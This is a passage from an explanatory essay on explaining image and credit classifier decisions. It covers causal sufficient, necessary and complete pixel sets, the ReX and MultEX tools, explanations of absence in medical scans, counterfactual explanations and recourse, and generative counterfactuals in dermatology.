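The choice of *K* determines how demanding the definition is. If *K* contains every possible image, the pixels have to guarantee the label whatever the rest of the image shows. A patch of snow would then fail to explain "wolf" if the classifier labeled even one image with the same snow "teapot". Most software uses a much smaller *K*, made up of the original image and copies with some parts covered.

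Even then, requiring a guarantee is often too strict, so Chockler and Halpern also use partial explanations, which have a "goodness" of (α, β). The pixels must produce the label in images from *K* with a probability of at least β. Among the images that have both the pixels and the label, the necessity condition must hold with a probability of at least α. A goodness of (1, 1) means that both conditions hold with certainty.

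The general theory needs a more complicated notion of cause than the one above. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Her throw was the cause, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. The theory identifies her throw as the cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and then removing her throw. This step is unnecessary for images as long as changing one pixel leaves all the others unchanged.

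Under that assumption, Chockler and Halpern prove that necessity follows from sufficiency when *K* contains all images. Suppose some pixels guarantee the label "cat" in every image. The smallest change that would give this photograph a different label must affect at least one of those pixels, because otherwise they would still guarantee "cat". So at least one of them belongs to an actual cause.

### Testing by masking

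*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives versions of these conditions that a program can check on a single image. Each pixel is either visible or masked, and the label to explain is the one the classifier gives the full image.

- A sufficient set is a group of pixels that gets the same label when everything else is masked, and that has no smaller part for which this is true.
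- A necessary set is a group of pixels whose masking changes the label when everything else stays visible, again with no smaller part that would do.
- A complete set passes both tests, and no smaller part of it passes both.

Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" if the muzzle is visible, or if the ears and tail are both visible. A photograph shows all three parts.

| Group of parts | Label when only these are visible | Label when only these are masked | Kind of set |
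|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | cat | cat | sufficient |
| Ears and tail | cat | cat | sufficient |
| Muzzle and ears | cat | not cat | necessary and complete |
| Muzzle and tail | cat | not cat | necessary and complete |
| Muzzle, ears and tail | cat | not cat | none, because smaller groups pass the same tests |

The muzzle is enough for the label but not needed, because the ears and tail together are also enough. To change the label, someone has to mask the muzzle and either the ears or the tail.

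Each sufficient set in the table shares at least one part with each necessary set. Kelly and Chockler prove that this always holds if uncovering more of an image never takes the original label away. If the two sets shared no part, the sufficient set could stay visible while the necessary one was masked, and the label would have to both stay the same and change.

The husky photograph has a simpler answer. The classifier still labels it "wolf" when only the snow is visible, and changes the label to "husky" when only the snow is masked. The snow alone is therefore a sufficient, necessary and complete set, so the biologist can call it the reason for the label without qualification.

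### One label, several correct explanations

If one person explains the "cat" label by the muzzle and another explains it by the ears and the tail, both are right. Chockler and Halpern use the example of an election to argue against insisting on a single explanation that mentions everything.

Three people, A, B and C, can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and the candidate needs only one vote to win. A's vote explains the victory, because the candidate wins whenever A votes for her. It is not an explanation under a simplified definition that Mothilal and colleagues proposed in 2021, which requires some part of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself. If all three people voted for the candidate, only changing all three votes would have changed the result, so the only explanation under this definition is that A, B and C all voted for her. Halpern's necessity condition is weaker,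 since A's vote only has to be part of a cause that may also include the votes of B and C.

Chockler and Halpern think the simplified definition goes against intuition, and for the question "why did she win?" they are surely right. But the definition is useful because it picks out exactly the complete sets, which are "muzzle and ears" and "muzzle and tail" in the cat example and all three votes in the election. A person who asks what it would have taken to overturn the result, rather than only why it happened, needs that longer answer.

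### How ReX searches for a sufficient set

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2<sup>50,176</sup> possible groups of pixels, which is too many to check. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that no efficient method is likely to exist even for confirming that a given group is a sufficient set with no unnecessary pixels. Their program, ReX, searches for a close approximation instead. Like LIME, it masks parts of the image and needs only the classifier's output, but it doesn't rely on other software to divide the image along visible edges.

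1. ReX cuts the image into four rectangles at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles, with the others masked.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient combination that includes it. If the parts in the cat example were rectangles, the muzzle would get 1, and the ears and the tail ½ each.
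4. It cuts the rectangles with high responsibility into four again and repeats the process. If two rectangles are only sufficient together, it keeps one visible while it divides the other. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility.
5. It does all this from 20 random starting cuts, averages the results and ranks the pixels.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, it uncovers the pixels in order of rank until the original label returns.

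The result is certain to be sufficient, because ReX has tested it on the classifier. It may contain some pixels that aren't needed for the label.

In one example, the network ResNet50 labels a photograph "bus" although a person is standing in front of the middle of the vehicle. ReX finds that the area around the rear tyre is enough for the label. It also finds a separate explanation around the front tyre, but that one is enough only with a small piece of the rear tyre added.

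### How much of the image is enough

Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to find complete sets. Their version uncovers pixels in one copy of the image and masks the same pixels in another, until the network gives the first copy the original label and no longer gives it to the second. They ran it on three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) and three public collections of photographs, including about 4,000 images from ImageNet. They also ran it with pixel rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM in place of ReX's own.

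| Method that ranked the pixels | Average size of sufficient sets | Average size of complete sets at the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% of the image | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | about 5% on ResNet50, about 61% on Swin_t | 59% |

A complete set "at the original confidence" must also give the label the same probability as the full image, to four decimal places. This extra requirement explains most of the difference between the two columns, because a few pixels can be enough to put a label in first place, but about half the image affects its exact probability.

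For example, ResNet50 labelled one photograph "wash basin" with a probability of 60%. The sufficient set was very small, and ResNet50 gave "wash basin" a probability of only 4% from that set alone, which can be enough to rank first among a thousand labels. The complete set raised the probability to about 76%, higher than for the whole photograph, so some of the remaining pixels must have lowered it. Kelly and Chockler had to uncover 82% of the image to get back to exactly 60%.

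ReX has a real advantage in the first column, but it ranks pixels specifically to find small sufficient sets, which LIME and Grad-CAM were not designed to do. The 4% also depends on the network. Chockler and colleagues found sufficient sets averaging 3% to 4% of the image for the networks ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but 14% to 22% for a vision transformer. They do not explain the difference.

Masking the complete set also supplies a foil that nobody had to state, because the classifier labels the rest of the image too. When Kelly and Chockler masked the complete set of a colobus monkey, which included its muzzle, ResNet50 labelled the rest "guenon", another kind of monkey. The network could evidently recognise a monkey from the remaining pixels but needed the masked ones to tell which kind. The foil is not always sensible. MobileNet had wrongly labelled another photograph "ox", with a probability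 of 29%, and without the complete set it labelled the photograph "moped".

### How many explanations a photograph has

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) measures how often a label has several explanations. Its program, MultEX, starts from ReX's ranking and moves a circular window over the image. It widens the window until the visible part gets the original label, then removes the pixels that aren't needed. The table gives MultEX's results for ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet photographs, counting only explanations that don't overlap.

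| Separate explanations found | Share of photographs | Share if each explanation must keep 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 52% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 25% | 3% |
| 5 or more | 22% | 1% |

Even by the stricter standard, nearly half the photographs had at least two explanations with no pixels in common. The true share may be higher, because the program searches from random starting points and can miss explanations.

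A tool that shows only one explanation can therefore hide a fault. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEX found three sufficient sets. Two included part of the racket and gave the label a probability of about 23%. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, with a probability of 25%. An auditor shown only one of the first two would have been satisfied. The network had presumably learned from its training photographs that rackets and tennis clothes appear together.

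The three researchers also cite a user study in which people valued having several explanations because these increased their confidence in the label and gave them more insight into how the classifier reached it. The increase in confidence is not always good, since the third explanation in the racket example ought to reduce confidence in the label.

An image can have far too many explanations for a tool to show a user all of them. For example, if a classifier answers "green" when at least half the pixels are green, and an image is entirely green, then any half of its pixels is a sufficient set. With 4 pixels there are 6 such sets, and with 20 pixels there are 184,756. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening prove that for any number of pixels, no classifier can have more sufficient sets than this one. Software has to select a few, such as those that overlap least, and the selection affects what the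 user learns.

Heat maps are also harder to test when an image has several explanations. In one test, researchers delete the pixels a map marks and measure how fast the label's probability falls. Chockler and colleagues describe a photograph of a starfish with four separate sets of pixels that are each enough for the label. The label survives until the deletions have damaged all four sets, so its probability falls slowly, which makes the map look bad even though it correctly marks all four.

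### The ladybird that became a newt

A few pixels can be enough for an image classifier to give a label, yet the label can change when more of the image is uncovered. ResNet50 labelled a photograph "ladybug" with a probability of 46%, and Kelly and Chockler found a small set of its pixels that was enough for that label. When they uncovered a few more pixels, the label changed to "adolescent newt", and it returned to "ladybug" when the whole photograph was uncovered. The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another, both a tiny fraction of the image.

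Addition alone can produce this effect. Suppose that in another photograph the snow adds 0.4 points to the lead of "wolf" over "husky", the ears subtract 0.5, and the muzzle adds 1.0.

| Visible parts | Lead of "wolf" over "husky" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | +0.4 | wolf |
| Snow and ears | −0.1 | husky |
| Snow, ears and muzzle | +0.9 | wolf |
| Ears and muzzle | +0.5 | wolf |

Here the snow is a sufficient set, but masking it doesn't change the label. The muzzle is the only necessary set, since masking it changes the label to "husky". The two sets don't overlap, so the rule that sufficient and necessary sets always overlap fails here. This is consistent with Kelly and Chockler's proof, because the rule can fail when uncovering pixels can remove a label. A biologist who was shown only the snow as an explanation would attribute the label to it, even though the classifier gives the same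 label when the snow is masked.

A sufficient set found by masking is thus enough for the label only when the rest of the image is blank. Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of sufficient set, for which the label must stay the same across a range of situations, such as every possible way of covering the rest of the image. No program can try them all, so theirs checks only the coverings it produces while masking and uncovering pixels.

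### Do a few scattered pixels explain anything?

In the ReX paper, the smallest explanation for the ladybird label covers less than 1% of the image. A person who sees only such a small set of pixels on a black background may not recognise an insect, so one can ask in what sense the pixels explain the label to anyone.

Kelly and Chockler say they don't mean to imply that causal explanations are easier to interpret than others. They are interested in dividing the pixels by function. Chockler and colleagues argue that a good explanation should show what information a classifier uses, even if a person wouldn't find it intuitive. If a classifier can recognise a ladybird from a few red and black specks, an explanation that shows the whole insect is easier to read but hides this.

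That reply is strong for a developer, who wants to find out how the network behaves. It is weaker for a radiologist, who has to decide about a patient and cannot compare a handful of grey pixels with her own reading of the scan. She can ask for a larger set by requiring the explanation to keep most of the original confidence. This requirement would also exclude cases like the wash basin, where the set leaves the label with a probability of 4%.

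The location of an explanation's pixels can be informative even when their content isn't. Chockler and colleagues used photographs in which people had outlined the main objects, and found that 57% to 64% of the pixels in ReX's explanations for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt lay inside the outlines. Some of the remaining pixels, more than a third of the total, may be shortcuts and others may be by-products of the masking, but we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

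### Masked images are unlike real ones

Classifiers learn from ordinary photographs. When ReX masks 96% of an image, the result hardly resembles anything in the training data, and the label may depend on how the network happens to react to large blank areas. If so, a sufficient set would reflect how the network treats heavily masked images rather than how it treated the biologist's photograph. The newt example makes this worry more serious, since few people would expect a network to behave that way on natural pictures.

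Chockler and colleagues defend masking by pointing out that objects in real photographs often stand in front of other objects. Covering a cat's ear leaves the pixels of its eye unchanged, so a partly covered image is still valid. They also tested ReX on photographs with black patches pasted over parts that the label didn't depend on. For ResNet50, 97% of the pixels in the explanations lay outside the patches, so the network was not simply responding to the patches.

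This defence works well against a different objection, that pixels are not independent and nobody can change one without changing others. Chockler and Halpern had themselves written in 2024 that pixels may be causally connected and that good explanations would need to account for this. The later paper answers that such connections exist between objects in the world, while the classifier receives only data, in which any pixel can change alone. But a person standing in front of a bus hides a small part of the picture, and it doesn't follow that a network reacts sensibly when only a tyre is left.

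The objection is weaker for necessary sets, because the test for them leaves most of the photograph intact if the set is small. A complete set must also pass that test, which makes it better evidence than a sufficient set alone. Kelly and Chockler's definitions also allow other ways of masking, such as replacing the hidden pixels with pixels from another photograph. If a patch of snow is labelled "wolf" on a black background, on a grey one and over a picture of a kitchen, the blank area can't be what produced the label. Their experiments used only one constant value for masked pixels, so the results don't show how much the sets would change with other kinds of masking. Other researchers avoid blank areas by altering the image so that it still looks real.

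Masking is less suitable for the credit applicant. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening acknowledge that their assumption of independence doesn't hold for tables of figures. A program can blank out an applicant's income and leave their monthly savings in place, but income and savings are linked in real life, so a model's decision about such an application may not mean much.

### Why "no tumour" is harder to explain

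When a radiologist asks why a classifier labelled a scan "tumour", a sufficient set can at least show her where to look. The label "no tumour" means that something is absent. If the classifier also gives this label to a completely masked scan, as it may well do, the masking definition leads to the absurd result that the only sufficient set is the empty one.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes sufficient and complete sets as less insightful for scans labelled "no tumour", because masking is used to locate a tumour and these scans have none. Chockler and Halpern add that the existing tools all begin by ranking pixels. A brain tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so every pixel matters equally for "no tumour" and there is no obvious way to rank them.

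Methods that use the network's internals can have the same difficulty. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a small network whose output is positive when an image contains no green pixel and negative when it does. Two standard explanation methods highlighted pixels of other colours and did not show that green mattered. The green pixel appeared only when the researchers looked instead for what makes the output as low as possible. A "no tumour" score could likewise be decided by a feature that is absent from the scan being explained.

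### When almost everyone is healthy

Chockler and Halpern argue that the full definition can cover explanations of absence without being changed. Pixels explain "no tumour" if setting them to their values in the image makes that label very likely, and if changing some of them, possibly along with other pixels, would change the label to "tumour". They see the rarity of tumours as the difficulty.

Suppose that 1 scan in 1,000 shows a tumour and that the classifier is always right. Among all scans that match a healthy scan at one pixel, say one near the left ear, about 99.9% get the label "no tumour". That pixel could also be part of a tumour if it and its neighbours had other values, so it meets the necessity condition too. By the definition, this pixel is an excellent partial explanation, and so is almost any other. Yet it gives no good reason to think that this patient has no tumour, because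 the label was already nearly certain before anyone looked at the pixel.

They propose taking the probabilities from scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and setting both α and β very close to 1. Suppose, for example, that 30% of referred patients have a tumour, always at one of four sites in the brain: 40% of the tumours are at site A, 30% at B, 20% at C and 10% at D. An explanation can rule out a site by including enough of its healthy pixels. The table shows how likely "no tumour" is once the explanation has ruled out the sites in the left column.

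| Sites ruled out | All people, 1 in 1,000 with a tumour | Referred patients, 30% with a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90% | 70% |
| A | 99.94% | 82% |
| A and B | 99.97% | 91% |
| A, B and C | 99.99% | 97% |
| A, B, C and D | 100% | 100% |

If β must be at least 95%, an explanation based on all people needs no pixels, while one based on referred patients must rule out A, B and C. If β is 99%, the explanation for referred patients must also rule out D. The pixel near the left ear is no longer enough, because it leaves the probability at roughly 70%.

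The explanation for the same scan and the same classifier can thus change with the group of patients used for comparison. This matches what the people involved want to know. The patient who still has symptoms belongs to the referred group, so he would rightly feel dismissed if a doctor told him that hardly anyone has a brain tumour.

### Ruling out the suspicious regions

Chockler and Halpern compare the result to how an expert radiologist explains "no tumour" to a colleague. She points to the most suspicious regions and says why the features there don't indicate a tumour, without going through the whole brain. The definition can imitate this if β is somewhat lower. With a β of 90%, the smallest explanation in the table rules out tumours only at A and B, the most likely sites. Another option is to restrict *K* to scans in which everything outside the suspicious regions is a neutral colour.

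She covers the sufficiency half of the definition when she says that certain pixels could not be part of a tumour, and the necessity half when she points out what would have to look different for her to diagnose one.

The comparison describes what an explanation should contain, but it is not a working program. Chockler and Halpern wrote in 2024 that no existing tool could explain absences, and they gave no experiment of their own. The sites in the table are likely for patients in general, whereas a radiologist may be suspicious because of a faint shadow in a particular scan. A program would need a way to find such shadows before it could rule them out.

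Medical knowledge could make the task easier. Suppose that every tumour covers a square of at least 10 by 10 pixels. On a scan of 200 by 200 pixels, a grid with one point every 10 pixels has 400 points, and any tumour would cover at least one of them. If all 400 pixels have values that no tumour could have, there is no tumour. Chockler and Halpern call this grid a "net". It uses 1% of the scan and amounts to a proof if the assumptions are right. They admit that it may be less natural than the radiologist's account. It treats every part of the brain alike, so the patient would learn nothing from it about the spot that worried his doctor.

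### Naming what is absent

People often mention something absent when they explain a judgement. Asked how they tell two twins apart, they may say that this is the one without the scar. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, turned this habit into a method. Their explanations have two parts. The pertinent positive is a smallest group of features whose presence is enough for the label, which is close to a sufficient set. The pertinent negative is a smallest group of features that must stay absent, because adding them would change the label. If *N*(*x*) is the label of image *x*, the program looks for the smallest addition δ such that

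$$N(x + \delta) \neq N(x)$$

where δ may add something to the image but not remove anything. The necessary sets described above work the other way round, since they consist of things that are present and whose removal changes the label.

*Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a handwritten 3. The pertinent positive is the part of the ink that is enough for the classifier to label the image 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top right that would turn the 3 into a 5 if it were added. The full explanation is that the image is labeled 3 because those strokes are present and that line is absent. The foil is 5, the label that adding the line would produce.

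Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, records of possible procurement fraud and measurements of brain activity. Adding something to a digit image has a clear meaning, because a black pixel is empty and a brighter one contains ink. In a colour photograph, however, no pixel value means empty. If the background is bright, brightening a dark object's pixels erases the object, but the program would count this as an addition.

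Luss and colleagues solve this by adding named features instead of brightness. Each feature, such as "glasses" or "dark lesion", has a number that rises as the feature becomes more visible. Their program looks for a realistic image, close to the original, that gets a different label while raising as few of these numbers as possible and lowering none. They applied it to photographs of skin lesions, faces and clothes, and report that a study with 200 participants confirmed the benefit of the contrastive information.

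For the label "no tumour", a pertinent negative would be the smallest spot that, if added to the scan, would make the classifier answer "tumour". The radiologist could see how large and how bright a spot has to be to change the label, and would notice if it had to be larger than the tumours she worries about. The smallest addition will often lie where the scan already looks most like a tumour, so it may lead her to the region she would have checked first. It may also lie where the classifier is easiest to fool. If a few bright pixels in a corner, outside the skull, were enough to change the label, she would learn about a weakness in the classifier rather than about the patient.

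## What would have changed the decision: counterfactual answers

A counterfactual explanation describes an imagined input that would have received a different label, such as the same scan with the smallest spot that would change "no tumour" to "tumour". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this answer without knowing anything about weights or layers, and the bank doesn't have to publish its model.

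### The nearest input with a different decision

Under the definition that Wachter and colleagues give, the explanation names some of the inputs and their actual values. It then gives other values that would have led to a different score if all the remaining inputs had stayed the same. Many changes fit this definition, and the ideal one is as small as possible. A program can search for it by solving

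$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is a candidate, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the candidate, and *y*′ is the score the person needs. The first term grows as the candidate's score gets further from *y*′, and the second grows as the candidate gets further from the original. The program finds the best candidate for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to *y*′. Ordinary training software can run this search because it works like training, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights.

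The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD<sub>k</sub>, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of input *k* from its median in the data. A change of £1,000 therefore counts for less where incomes vary a lot. Adding up plain differences, rather than their squares, also tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to explain to a person.

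"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" shows how such answers can go wrong, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, the researchers searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. They first measured the size of a change by adding up the squared differences without scaling them, and the search returned values such as 0.3 for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, although such averages normally stop at about 4. After they adjusted the differences for how widely each input varies, the search gave the same student an average of 2.9 and a much better exam score.

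### Three true answers to one refusal

Suppose a bank computes

score = 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt ratio + 0.1 × years in job

with income in thousands and the debt ratio as a percentage of what the applicant owns. It lends if the score is at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 40 and 2 years in the job gets 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the bank refuses. Any one of three changes would have made up the missing 0.4 points.

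| Change | Score after the change | Distance if the MADs are 10, 10 and 3 | Distance if the MADs are 5, 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 38 instead of 30 | 1.9 − 1.6 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Debt ratio of 30 instead of 40 | 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 years in the job instead of 2 | 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.6 = 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

All three answers are true, but each names a change that would have been sufficient, not one that was necessary. An applicant who hears only the answer about income could easily conclude that the bank requires an income of 38. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons among counterfactual answers, and finds that nearly all existing methods belong to one family, which gives sufficient reasons for a single input.

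The last two columns represent two banks that use the same formula but have different customers. The first would report income as the nearest change, and the second would report years in the job. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object to this arbitrariness in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The other customers' figures determine how many thousands in income count as much as a year of work, but they don't reflect how hard either change would be for this applicant.

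An older way to choose a reason, familiar from American credit law, is to compare the applicant with people who barely passed and name the factor on which the applicant falls furthest behind. If those people have on average an income of 32, a debt ratio of 35 and 3 years in the job, the applicant scores 0.1 points lower than they do on income, 0.2 on debt and 0.1 on years. The bank would then name the debt ratio because it counted most against the applicant, whereas a counterfactual would give the smallest change that would have led to approval.

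The smallest change that would alter a decision can leave out an important factor. If a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the decision depended on.

In practice, the bank chooses which of the true answers to give. Barocas and colleagues point out that it could choose in its own interest. For example, if several interest rates are possible, it could describe the change that would qualify the applicant for the loan most profitable to the bank.

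Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, so that they can pick one that suits them. This seems the fairest solution, but it reveals the whole rule if the model is simple. An applicant who learns that 8 more in income, 10 points less in the debt ratio and 4 more years each have the same effect can work out that the weights are in the proportion 5 : 4 : 10. The same answers reveal the threshold, so the applicant can predict the bank's decision about anyone. A large network would take many more answers to reconstruct. Still, Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms will adopt a method that fails to protect their models.

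### Recourse: changes a person can make

An applicant may care less about the refusal than about how to get the loan next time. Recourse is a change the affected person can make that would reverse the decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for the cheapest such change in models that add up weighted inputs:

$$\min_a\ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1 \ \text{ and } \ a \in A(x)$$

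where +1 means approval and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes open to this person. The set leaves out becoming younger or owning half a credit card, and it lets someone gain a doctorate but not lose one. The program can list several ways to approval. In an invented example, a person could cut their credit cards from 5 to 3, reduce their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open a savings account and a retirement account.

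If no change in the set works, the program proves it. Suppose that within a year our applicant can raise their income to at most 32, reduce their debt ratio to 36 at best, and reach 3 years in the job. Doing all of this gives a score of 1.6 − 1.44 + 0.3 = 0.46, so they have no recourse this year. The three counterfactuals in the table are still true, but the applicant can't use any of them yet. Recourse can also be unrealistic, for example if it requires someone to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million.

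Ustun and colleagues say that the changes they find need not reflect the main reasons for a decision. If an old bankruptcy did most to lower an applicant's score, the easiest change might still be to open a savings account. An applicant told only to do that would not learn that the bankruptcy had counted most against them.

Even a change that a person can make may be poor advice if it brings other changes with it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 gets only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this situation save 30% of their salary, so that a higher salary also raises the balance. The effect of a raise then takes three steps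 to compute:

1. Find the part of the balance that the salary doesn't explain: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recompute the balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, and the raise in the counterfactual was two and a half times as large. Side effects can also hurt the person. In another example, farmers who follow a recommendation to plant rice at a higher altitude also get lower temperatures, so the predicted harvest may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on just the inputs named in a counterfactual is sure to reverse the decision only if those inputs don't affect any others.

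One proposal is to search for the action that would change the decision with the least effort, taking all its consequences into account, instead of the nearest set of figures that would do so. This requires equations for how salary affects savings, and banks rarely have reliable ones. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), no recommended action can be guaranteed to change the decision without the full causal model. A later method requires only knowledge of which inputs affect which others, but it guarantees success only with high probability.

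### Four hidden assumptions, and what can be said for them

Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions behind the belief that such answers are useful. The first is that a change in a figure corresponds to an action. An applicant told that an income of 38 would have been enough might find a new job that pays that much. Their years in the job then drop to zero, the score is 1.9 − 1.6 + 0 = 0.3, and the bank refuses again. If they had stayed for two more years and got a raise to 34, they would have scored 1.7 − 1.6 + 0.4 = 0.5. The bank had not mentioned years in the job, so the applicant had no reason to stay. Karimi and colleagues' method handles this case if the bank knows how people usually get raises. A simpler remedy is to add what must stay the same, as in "an income of 38, in your present job".

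The second assumption is that the data show how changes in different inputs compare. Each change could instead be measured by how hard it is for the applicant, and Ustun and colleagues' software accepts any cost function from a broad class. But its built-in cost functions use the applicant's rank among other people, so they still rely on the distribution of the data. One person may easily get a raise that is impossible for another person at the same rank.

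The third assumption is that the decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one to get a loan. A bank could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but it would have to collect that information. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because an explanation meant to respect people's autonomy would then invade their privacy. Letting applicants choose among several answers avoids this problem but reveals more of the model.

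The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, that increasing a given input always moves the score in the same direction, and that there are only two outcomes. Banks regularly retrain credit models. Suppose our applicant reduces the debt ratio to 30 over a year and now scores 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, but the bank has meanwhile raised the threshold to 0.7. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues would treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the bank must lend to anyone who has made the recommended change. That protects the applicant, but in a recession it could commit the bank to loans that have become much riskier. If the promise had an expiry date, the applicant and the bank would share the risk.

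A model whose score can both rise and fall with years in a job might favour people with two to four years over those with five or more, so someone who waits too long does worse. Developers can prevent this by training the model under the constraint that more years never lower the score. The problem with two outcomes is even easier to fix, because the bank can state the interest rate its answer applies to.

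These objections undermine using the explanation as advice, but they mostly leave it intact as an account of the past decision. It is still true that an income of 38, with everything else unchanged, would have got the loan.

### The nearest image usually looks the same

A patient whose scan shows a tumour has no use for recourse of this kind, because editing the scan wouldn't remove the tumour. Counterfactuals for images are valuable because they explain what the classifier responds to, but the method that works for the credit model fails on images.

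The nearest image with a different label is usually an adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's label. This is possible because small changes to many numbers add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose "wolf" leads "husky" by 1.5 points, and changing any one number by 1 in the right direction reduces the lead by 0.00001. Changing all of them this way, which no one could see, reduces the lead by 1.505, enough to change the label to "husky".

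Replacing the snow with grass might change a third of the numbers by about 100 each, or roughly 5 million in total. The invisible change adds up to only 150,528. A program that looks for the smallest total change will therefore leave the snow in place, even if a person would want to hear about the snow.

Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem in 2017, noting that researchers who try to fool classifiers already compute the smallest change that alters a label. They called the result "a counterfactual by a different name" and suggested informally that these altered images, known as adversarial examples, lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that counterfactuals could not reliably explain image labels until researchers had a better way to describe that space. A developer can learn from an adversarial example that the classifier is fragile, but the biologist who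 compares it with her photograph learns nothing about wolves, huskies or snow.

### Changes that a person can see

An image generator learns from many images to produce new ones like them, so it can serve as an approximate description of real images. If the search uses only pictures the generator can make, invisible speckles are much less likely and the changes tend to affect fur, ears or ground. One common kind of generator, the generative adversarial network, trains a network that produces images against another that tries to tell them from real ones.

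StylEx (Lang and colleagues, 2021) trains an image generator with the classifier's output as a guide, then looks for individual settings in the generator that change the label. One setting might open a dog's mouth and another might alter its ears, so a user can try them separately. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of network to make counterfactual medical images for people without medical training. They argue that these images suit medicine because the relevant information often lies in texture and structure, which a highlighted region doesn't convey.

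Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The software adds noise to the photograph, then removes it in small steps. At each step it nudges the picture towards a higher probability for the chosen label while keeping it close to the original. On the research blog Machine Learning for Science, the developers of one such method give the example of turning a horse into a zebra, where the coat should gain stripes and the background should stay the same.

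The same developers asked for a counterfactual with the label "bee", and the method added flowers but no bee. The classifier had learned from many pictures of bees on flowers, and flowers alone were enough for it to assign the label. The counterfactual shows this very clearly. A heat map of a real bee photograph might also have marked the flowers, but a reader could have mistaken that for imprecision around the bee.

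### What two dermatologists saw change

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generated images to examine five skin cancer classifiers in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, published in a journal in December 2023. A preprint had appeared that May as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. DeGrave also led the study of COVID-19 X-rays described earlier. Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were publicly available phone apps. The others were ModelDerm, an academic classifier whose later version gained approval in Europe; DeepDerm, a copy of a classifier whose developers had called it "dermatologist-level"; and SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. All five had to distinguish melanomas from harmless marks that resemble them.

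The researchers trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and image collection. Training each one took between a week and a month. There were two collections, one of close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and one of ordinary photographs. From each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two experienced dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which. They said which looked more like a melanoma and described, in their own words, every difference they noticed. After the dermatologists had compared 100 pairs each, the researchers grouped their descriptions into a list to speed up the remaining comparisons.

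| What changed | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
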